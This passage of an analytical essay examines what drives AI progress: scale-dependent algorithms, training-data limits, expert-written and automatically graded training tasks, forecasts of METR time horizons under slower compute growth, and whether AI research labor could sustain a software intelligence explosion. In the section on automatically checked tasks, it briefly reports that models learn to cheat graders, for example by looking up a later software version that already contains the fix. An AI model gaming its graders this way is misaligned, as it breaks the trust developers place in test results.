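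The experiments leave out data and everything after pretraining, both important sources of recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, but nobody has measured this properly. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent pretraining methods can't easily explain that, but better data probably can.

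### Would a halt in compute growth slow algorithms too?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Most of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from innovations whose benefit grows with training compute.
2. Much of the measured progress therefore came from using existing innovations at larger scale, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.
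3. Such innovations may look unimpressive in small experiments, so without larger ones researchers would also find fewer of them.
4. If future innovations resemble past ones, a halt in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress in both ways.

A scale-dependent innovation still helps when compute is constant, but its benefit stops growing, so the 88% share doesn't mean that 88% of progress would disappear. If developers had already been using 10²² FLOP per model in 2012, the switch from LSTMs to transformers would have given them the full 352-fold gain at once. One of several estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) counts only scale-independent gains, which were 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. That estimate is too pessimistic as a forecast for constant compute because it excludes gains from any new scale-dependent innovations.

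Forethought made a better comparison, using an earlier version of the paper with somewhat higher totals. With growing compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to 13, so progress is roughly half as fast. Even this may overstate progress with constant compute, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, and progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have been very slow after that.

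The step about discovery is harder to check. Larger experiments make a scale-dependent innovation easier to recognize. For example, a badly built transformer might lose to a carefully tuned LSTM in a small test, but it would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If compute stopped growing, though, researchers could still run experiments at the largest scale already available, which they may not have explored thoroughly.

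The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the future will resemble the past, since the evidence for it comes from two innovations. Forethought points out that the lesson could even be the opposite. If each new scale of compute makes different innovations possible, a halt at 10²⁷ FLOP might leave developers with more undiscovered methods than a halt at 10¹⁸ would have.

### Davidson's correction

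Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms bias estimates of progress but argues that the bias is probably small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concerns whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. Forecasts of such improvement use past growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is too high a figure if part of that growth came from increasing compute.

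The size of the overestimate depends on how often companies measure algorithmic progress. Suppose a company discovers a method whose benefit grows with compute, increases its training compute 1,000-fold over several years, and then compares the result with the methods it used before. The whole increase in the method's benefit counts as algorithmic progress. If the company instead compares each new model with the previous year's methods, at most one year's increase counts, because after that the previous year's methods include the new one.

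Davidson illustrates the remaining bias with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods. The usual measure is how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. To correct the bias, the company should estimate what the 2026 methods achieve with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that.

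| Illustrative numbers | Usual measure | Compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | about 3× | 2.5× |

We can roughly check these numbers against Gundlach and colleagues' curves. Suppose the benefits of all the new methods of 2026 depended on scale as strongly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. Tripling the compute would then raise those benefits by a factor of about 1.5, so the year's efficiency gain, 3.3 by the usual measure (10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵), would shrink to about 2.2 at constant compute. If compute had grown fivefold in the year, which is closer to the actual trend at the frontier, the gain would shrink to just under 2. Efficiency would then double about every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought also found this,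 though from the same experiments. The bias could therefore be larger than in Davidson's example, but it wouldn't account for most of the measured progress.

The argument depends on a guess about how companies measure efficiency, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it. The argument applies less well to public estimates that cover a decade, such as Ho and colleagues'. It also corrects only the measurement of innovations researchers have already found. If they would find fewer without growing compute, even the corrected figure is too high.

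### A partly separate driver

Algorithms therefore seem to be a partly separate source of progress. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress measured at about 3 times a year would probably slow at first to between 2 and 2.5 times a year. That would still be faster than the 1.49-fold yearly growth in computation per dollar, so better methods alone could keep AI improving faster than hardware for a while.

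How long this could last is much less certain. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes in eleven years, and the smaller improvements added little. If progress depends on rare changes like the transformer, it could stall for years between them, since compute would no longer be growing and making existing methods more valuable.

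## Training data as a source of progress and a possible limit

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency can't separate better methods from better data. The difference affects how long progress can last. Developers can use a good method again in every later model, but text they have already trained on several times adds little. "Data" also covers three things that may run out at different times:

- *Human text* is what people have written for their own purposes, most of it now on the web.
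- *Selection* is the work of choosing and cleaning the part of that text that improves a model most.
- *Material made for training* includes answers that experts write for pay, tasks with automatic checks, and text that AI models generate.

### What better selection has contributed

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because developers add more and better data and use more compute to produce it. He isn't convinced that models need many fewer examples to learn something than they did a few years ago.

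In September 2026, Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that compares data with methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for a language model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection had pages from across the whole web that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten benchmarks because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different texts.

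At the largest budget, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (1.24-fold a year). Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient (1.57-fold a year). The two gains overlap a good deal, because without overlap they would multiply to about 44-fold.

GPT-6 Astra used roughly 90 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and data may matter less at that scale. A small model can't learn much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering would also leave so little text for a large model that developers would have to train on it dozens of times. In addition, many newer methods help more at larger scale, so tests on small models understate their value. For both reasons, the experiment probably overstates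 data's share of progress at the frontier.

The benchmarks are also fairly easy and consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on them than models trained on the older Reddit-based collection. The Pile models might have done better on a programming test.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives data the largest share of the savings in a comparison of GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent small model. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to better data (8×), cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×) and software that uses the hardware better (2.5×). All of these figures except the one for hardware are guesses, and they too concern a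 very small model.

Selecting training data depends little on the outside economy, since AI companies do it with their own researchers and chips. But it can't continue indefinitely. Most of the collections Patel and Han used are subsets of the same web archive, Common Crawl, and once developers have found its best text, they need new text.

### How long human text will last

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised with figures from 2024) is the best-known forecast of when human text will run out. It estimates that Google's index contains 250 billion pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

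Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training. But developers can train on the same text several times, which can be as useful as having 3 to 5 times as much of it. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 33, to between 330 and 500 trillion tokens, so a single training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. They expected it about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is optimal, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

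This forecast still looks reasonable. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data is about 20 training tokens per weight. If OpenAI had followed this rule and spent all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute on pretraining, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens, a seventh of the effective stock. By the same rule, the full stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers would reach that scale in the summer of 2029 if training compute grows fourfold a year. If they trained smaller models on more text per weight, they would use up the stock at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in early 2028.

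High-quality text may already be scarce enough to slow progress somewhat. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of such text on the web made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Pretraining hasn't stalled either. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February 2026, though this could be partly due to model-generated text.

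Developers could also train on images, video and audio. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that online images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. Because the optimal amount of data grows only with the square root of compute, ten times as much data would support training runs with 100 times as much compute. But nobody knows how much video helps a model write software or reason about mathematics.

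Social networks and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens of private text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, training on this text would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and competing companies own different parts of the text.

AI depends on the rest of society for human text, which people wrote over decades for other reasons and developers could mostly collect for free. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of human text to grow by no more than 10% a year, since the number of internet users is growing slowly and each user doesn't seem to be writing much more. If AI needed new human text in proportion to its past growth, its progress would soon have to slow.

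Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Buying knowledge from experts

AI companies instead buy small amounts of material from specialists. Lawyers, doctors and scientists write example answers, grade AI models' answers or design tasks for the models. DePue estimates that companies spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers. Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* put spending on training data at more than $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. Spending is growing fast. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that one supplier, Handshake, has nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from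 AI training, up from $550 million.

These sums are still small next to the cost of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic alone spend about $90 billion a year on it, roughly ten times what the whole industry spends on data. This suggests that expert data isn't the main driver of progress, but a cheap input can still be essential, as Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* illustrates. If a model attempts a task 64 times, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and each million tokens costs $15, one training run spends $480 on the task. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400, so a company that saves a few hundred dollars on a badly designed task may waste much more in compute. Mechanize sells such tasks, but it is right that companies need both good tasks and compute.

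Expert data may be a one-time gain because its quality comes from skills that already exist. Forethought argues that developers are now extracting these skills from people's heads or from products such as complex software. As models approach the level of the best experts, the experts have less to show them. Beyond this "human-quality ceiling", developers have to create better examples than any that exist, which is harder. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown, not to stop progress. It adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

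DePue thinks plenty of human knowledge could still be turned into training data. Much of what people know about their work, such as undocumented procedures and how to handle unusual cases, has never appeared online. The last pieces of this knowledge may be the most valuable, because a model that can do all of a job is worth much more than one that can do 99% of it. On this view, a company can collect this knowledge and improve its models in one profession after another. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the gains will continue indefinitely, because each profession has a limited amount of knowledge to collect and its members produce more at an ordinary human pace.

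Spending on expert data can't keep growing at the projected rate either. DePue expects it to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to nearly double every year. At that rate, it would reach 1% of current world output less than four years later. Expert data ties AI to the wider economy more closely than chips do, because an hour of a surgeon's time doesn't get cheaper every year as computing does. In the long run, the expert hours companies buy can't grow much faster than the supply of experts, although AI tools may help each expert produce more.

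### Tasks with automatic checks

A reinforcement learning task consists of an instruction and a grader, a program that scores the result. For example, the instruction may be to fix a bug in a piece of software, and the grader runs tests to check whether the software now works.

Such tasks turn a small amount of human work into a large amount of training data. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, on the order of 100,000 times as much. Games need even less human material. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without records of human games.

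People still have to build most of the tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and start-ups that do this work, who mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A realistic copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack, in which a model can practice office work, may cost around $300,000. Checking experts' work was harder than finding the experts. Models also learn to cheat, for instance by looking up a later version of the software that already contains the fix, so builders have to revise the graders many times.

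As models improve, they also use up their training tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. DePue writes that hard tasks are already running short. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that people can't write thousands more by hand for every field, which is why researchers are trying to generate them automatically.

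Automatic generation is plausible because it is often easier to set a hard problem than to solve it. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers to create a problem with a known answer, but finding the primes from their product is very hard. This approach works best in mathematics and programming. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Decoder objects that most work depends heavily on context, and that even if an expert's solution is good, it is hard to tell whether a different one would also have been good. The researcher sells specialized datasets and so benefits from this view, but it fits what one founder told Barber and Denain, that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other skills.

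### Replacing human text with compute

Models can also write the text for pretraining, and they produce plenty of it. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's ordinary output won't usually become better than that model.

Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to overcome this by having the older model reason step by step. A new model trained with ten times the compute of the old one would have about 3.2 times as many weights and need about 3.2 times as much text. In earlier research, step-by-step reasoning used ten times as much compute per answer and improved the answers about as much as training with ten times the compute would have.

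Writing a token normally takes the old model about 2 operations per weight, or 20 with the extra reasoning. Training the new model on that token takes 6 operations per weight, and the new model has 3.2 times as many weights, so training takes about 19 operations for each weight of the old model. Generating the text therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, and the total compute doubles.

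The estimate is speculative, and in 2024 nobody had yet shown that the method worked for pretraining at the scale of a leading model. If developers train one model after another on generated text, the output can become increasingly uniform and unrealistic, which researchers call model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Where a program or another model can check the text, developers can generate many versions and keep the best, but errors in the checking limit how much this helps. Generated text is therefore most promising in fields where answers can be checked automatically. Bengio and colleagues still count the supply of training data after 2030 among the main unknowns.

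To the extent that generated data works, it makes AI developers less dependent on human writers and experts but more dependent on chips and electricity. Training compute currently grows fourfold a year, and at that rate a doubling of the compute needed would set developers back half a year. If growth fell to 1.53-fold a year, the same doubling would set them back more than a year and a half.

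## Whether slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress

Slower growth in compute could hold AI back because training runs would grow more slowly. Researchers would also have less compute for testing new methods, so algorithms might improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in one model, which predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

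Growth rates here are in doublings per year, so slowing from fourfold annual growth (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling) halves the rate.

### From compute to time horizon

The model starts with the equation

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The equation implies that

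growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that doubling effective compute makes the horizon 37% longer.

To work out how fast A grows, they use an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors on Moore's law, published in 1995 to describe research in a whole economy:

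dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the improvement in efficiency per unit of time, and E is the research input. Jones used the number of researchers, but Whitfill and colleagues use experimental compute. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much additional input helps. If λ is 0.5, for example, researchers need four times as much compute to make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same input every year, efficiency would improve by a constant percentage if β were zero, but if β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

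Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Algorithmic progress slows when it is faster than this rate, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then rises faster than the input, and it speeds up when it is slower. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at recent growth rates, algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new pace within months of a change in the input's growth rate. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

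One estimate of λ/β at OpenAI is 0.95. With that value, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7-fold a year if experimental compute grows fourfold, and 1.9-fold if compute only doubles.

The last step assumes that companies always divide their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

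With the estimates above, γ × (1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. If R&D compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 7 months, the same as METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows twofold, the horizon doubles every 14 months. If compute grows 1.53-fold, its long-run rate once spending can't outgrow the economy, the horizon doubles every 22 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The result depends on γ staying constant, which means F has to be a power law. A graph of time horizon against training compute, with both scales logarithmic, should then be a straight line for any fixed set of methods, and better methods should move the line up without changing its slope.

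To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods and data. For Llama, the researchers ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred the horizons from other benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points, across which compute varied by a factor of about 10,000.

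They then fitted parallel lines to the points, one for each combination of family and benchmark. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay on its line. At the largest sizes, however, the horizons rose less than predicted.

The training data may explain some of this. Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had much less text per weight than the smallest. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's pretraining loss with the best balance of model size and data. Using these figures instead raised R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

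The test supports a power law over the range it covers but is weak evidence for the rest of the model. It can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because the methods don't change within each family. Both families also date from 2024, before most developers used much reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

### What OpenAI's spending plans implied

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. They then forecast the growth of the time horizon by dividing its past growth by the past growth of compute, and multiplying the result by the future growth they expected in compute.

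The expected growth in compute came from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Compute was projected to stay near its old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. For the years after 2030, the researchers kept the growth rate from the forecasts' final year. They assumed throughout that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate.

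In this projection, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend had continued. Reaching 80% success on such tasks is delayed by seven years. That delay is longer because the tasks AI can do with 80% success are shorter to begin with, so more of the increase in their length has to happen after growth in computing power has slowed.

If the returns to compute diminish as the flattening curve suggests, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks come seven years late instead of two. But this projection already looks too pessimistic. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models in November 2026 had a horizon of up to 27 hours, less than one doubling away from a 40-hour week.

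### The delay from today's starting point

The same method gives much shorter delays if it starts from the figures of November 2026. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the growth rate halved immediately, each doubling would take 7.2 months, and the increase would take about 19 months instead of 9.5.

The table includes some other milestones. For 80% success, it assumes that the horizon is a quarter as long as at 50%.

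| Milestone | Doublings needed | Months at the current pace | Months at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week, 50% success | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 167-hour month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 167-hour month, 80% success | 4.6 | 17 | 33 |
| 2,000-hour year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 | 45 |

At half the current pace, models would reach one-month tasks in mid-2028, which is still earlier than the no-slowdown date in the original forecast. If the pace halved only in January 2028, models would already have reached one-month tasks, and one-year tasks would be delayed by about nine months. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how far AI has advanced when the slowdown starts.

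The starting point is uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which take about four months at the current pace and nine at half that pace. The calculation also applies only to well-specified tasks with checkable answers.

### Adding researchers to the equation

The model's most important premise is that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so the number of researchers has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues chose this premise partly to keep the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve its own software faster and faster without more chips.

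In an appendix, they replace E in Jones's equation with E^(1−α) × L^α. L is research labor, and α (alpha) is its weight relative to compute, which they put at 0.67 for OpenAI. The growth of the time horizon becomes

growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β)α × growth of labor]

They estimate a coefficient of 1.31 for compute growth and 0.64 for labor growth. Using the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

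The next table applies the formula to a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year, for several rates of labor growth.

| Yearly growth of research labor | Horizon doubling time, compute growing 4× | Horizon doubling time, compute growing 2× | Fall in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor left out of the model | 6.8 months | 13.6 months | 50% |
| 1.6× | 8.6 months | 15.1 months | 43% |
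| 3× | 7.3 months | 11.4 months | 36% |
| 10× | 5.6 months | 7.7 months | 28% |

Human researchers don't change the result much. Compute has about twice the weight of labor because it counts in both the training run and the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a range for staff growth at leading AI companies, with a threefold increase at the top. A shortage of money would slow hiring as well as growth in compute. If both growth rates halved, the growth of the horizon would also halve, as in the simple model.

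AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference. Research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset the fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company could hire people that fast, but the amount of work AI does might grow at that rate.

Even then, the extra labor would help only if researchers could make good use of it without more experiments. The formula assumes that labor and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure this. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so more researchers can make up for scarce compute. Its other model accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as training runs grow. In that model, labor and compute are strong complements, so more researchers achieve almost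 nothing without more compute.

These results are nearly opposite, and the data on wages and research compute are too poor to show which is right. The type of experiment matters because a team can learn a lot with little compute if it can test ideas on models a thousand times smaller than those at the frontier. But if an idea has to work in a nearly full-sized model before anyone can trust the result, even a very large team has to wait for the chips.

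### Proportional budgets and parallel lines

The other premises matter less, or would make a compute slowdown worse. For example, companies could change how they divide compute between training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs. Raising this to 20% would immediately double its training compute and reduce its experimental compute by only 11%. In the model, that would eventually have about the same effect as 35% more R&D compute. But at fourfold yearly growth, compute increases by that much in under three months, so this change could delay a slowdown only briefly.

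The model also assumes that growth in compute caused the growth of the time horizon, on the grounds that both were exponential from 2019 to 2025. But the number of researchers and the amount of training data also grew exponentially, and a model based on either could fit the same straight line. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time was again 196 days, though the fit was slightly less straight. Because compute and the time horizon have both grown steadily, their trends can't show what would happen to the time horizon if growth in compute slowed.

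Finally, the model assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. The parallel lines for Llama and Qwen fit this assumption. But both are modern transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found a large difference in slope only between transformers and LSTMs.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a formula in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the quality of the algorithms, C is compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and C is 10, in arbitrary units, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving the algorithms to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400. If compute stopped growing, capability would stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend that much on scale, but to the extent that they do, more research labor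 can't make up for slower growth in training compute.

### The speed-up of 2025 and 2026

The simple model fits the recent speed-up poorly. The doubling time of the horizon fell from about seven months to 3.6 months. Under the model, growth in R&D compute should therefore have risen from fourfold a year to about 15-fold.

Compute grew much more slowly than that. Anthropic's spending on it has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even if computation per dollar had kept improving 1.49-fold a year, compute would have grown only sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI.

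One explanation is that AI has become a significant source of research labor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the figure is 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

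In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) rejects the strongest bottleneck views because progress roughly doubled while only labor accelerated. If compute were the only limit on research, the additional labor should have made little difference. Bottlenecks could still appear later. METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

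*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes more of the acceleration to compute. It uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With constant compute, doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labor. If compute grows along with labor, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its more productive researchers more R&D compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about training compute, because R&D compute also includes experiments. But since Anthropic's total spending grew at a steady rate, R&D would have had to take a growing share of it.

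Labor probably can't explain the whole change in the time horizon either. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labor, research labor would have to grow about 170-fold a year to produce a doubling time of 3.6 months with fourfold compute growth. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. The 170-fold figure depends on rough estimates, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something outside the model also changed.

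Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best. In the model's terms, a new training method changed the function F, so the same effective compute produced a longer horizon. Part of the speed-up could then be a one-time gain. Developers initially used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large part of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

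The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore counts against strict proportionality, but not against the idea that compute matters. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the equation with labor suggests that the time horizon would grow roughly 30% to 45% more slowly. The loss could be larger if AI does more of the research, because AI systems that do research also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips would have to divide them among training runs, experiments and the AI systems that design the experiments.

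## Whether AI can keep up its own pace by doing AI research

AI companies can't hire people fast enough to make up for slower growth in computing power, but AI labor might grow fast enough, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labor.

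The argument that AI could sustain its own progress has three premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do the work that human researchers now do on AI software.
2. The additional research labor will speed up algorithmic progress enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.
3. None of this requires more chips, either to run the AI researchers or to test their ideas.
4. Therefore AI can keep improving at its present pace, or even accelerate, on a fixed amount of hardware.

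The accelerating version is called a *software intelligence explosion*, where "software" means everything except the hardware, including training data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then be much faster than today for a while, even if the second premise were false, but whether it stayed fast would depend on that premise.

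### The returns to research

The parameter r, the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It corresponds to the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation.

The case where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips shows why 1 is the threshold. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do research twice as fast. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, so it takes less time. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

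| Returns to research | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for four successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| r = 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| r = 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

AI could keep its present pace with an r somewhat below 1, because hardware will probably keep improving. If AI does all the research, the research effort grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software, so in the long run

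growth of efficiency = r × (growth of hardware + growth of efficiency)

Solving this shows that effective compute grows 1/(1 − r) times as fast as hardware, measured in doublings per year. Computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, or 0.58 doublings. If r is 0.8, effective compute would grow five times as fast, at 2.9 doublings or about 7-fold a year, without an increase in spending. Fourfold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency together give 12-fold growth, and matching that would take an r of about 0.84. AI would still depend on the chip industry, but it could improve much faster than chips do.

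Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. Forethought assumes that efficiency doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, and concludes that it is probably growing faster than research effort. The next table gives r for other combinations.

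| Yearly growth of efficiency | r if research effort grows 2× | r if it grows 3× | r if it grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4× | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Published estimates of efficiency growth cover this whole range, and the higher ones are probably too high for a world with fixed hardware, because some algorithms' gains depend on scale. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes the experts' disagreement to this lack of strong evidence, since earlier work relied on flawed data and models. We therefore can't tell from historical data whether r is above 1, or even above 0.84.

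### METR's assessment of Anthropic

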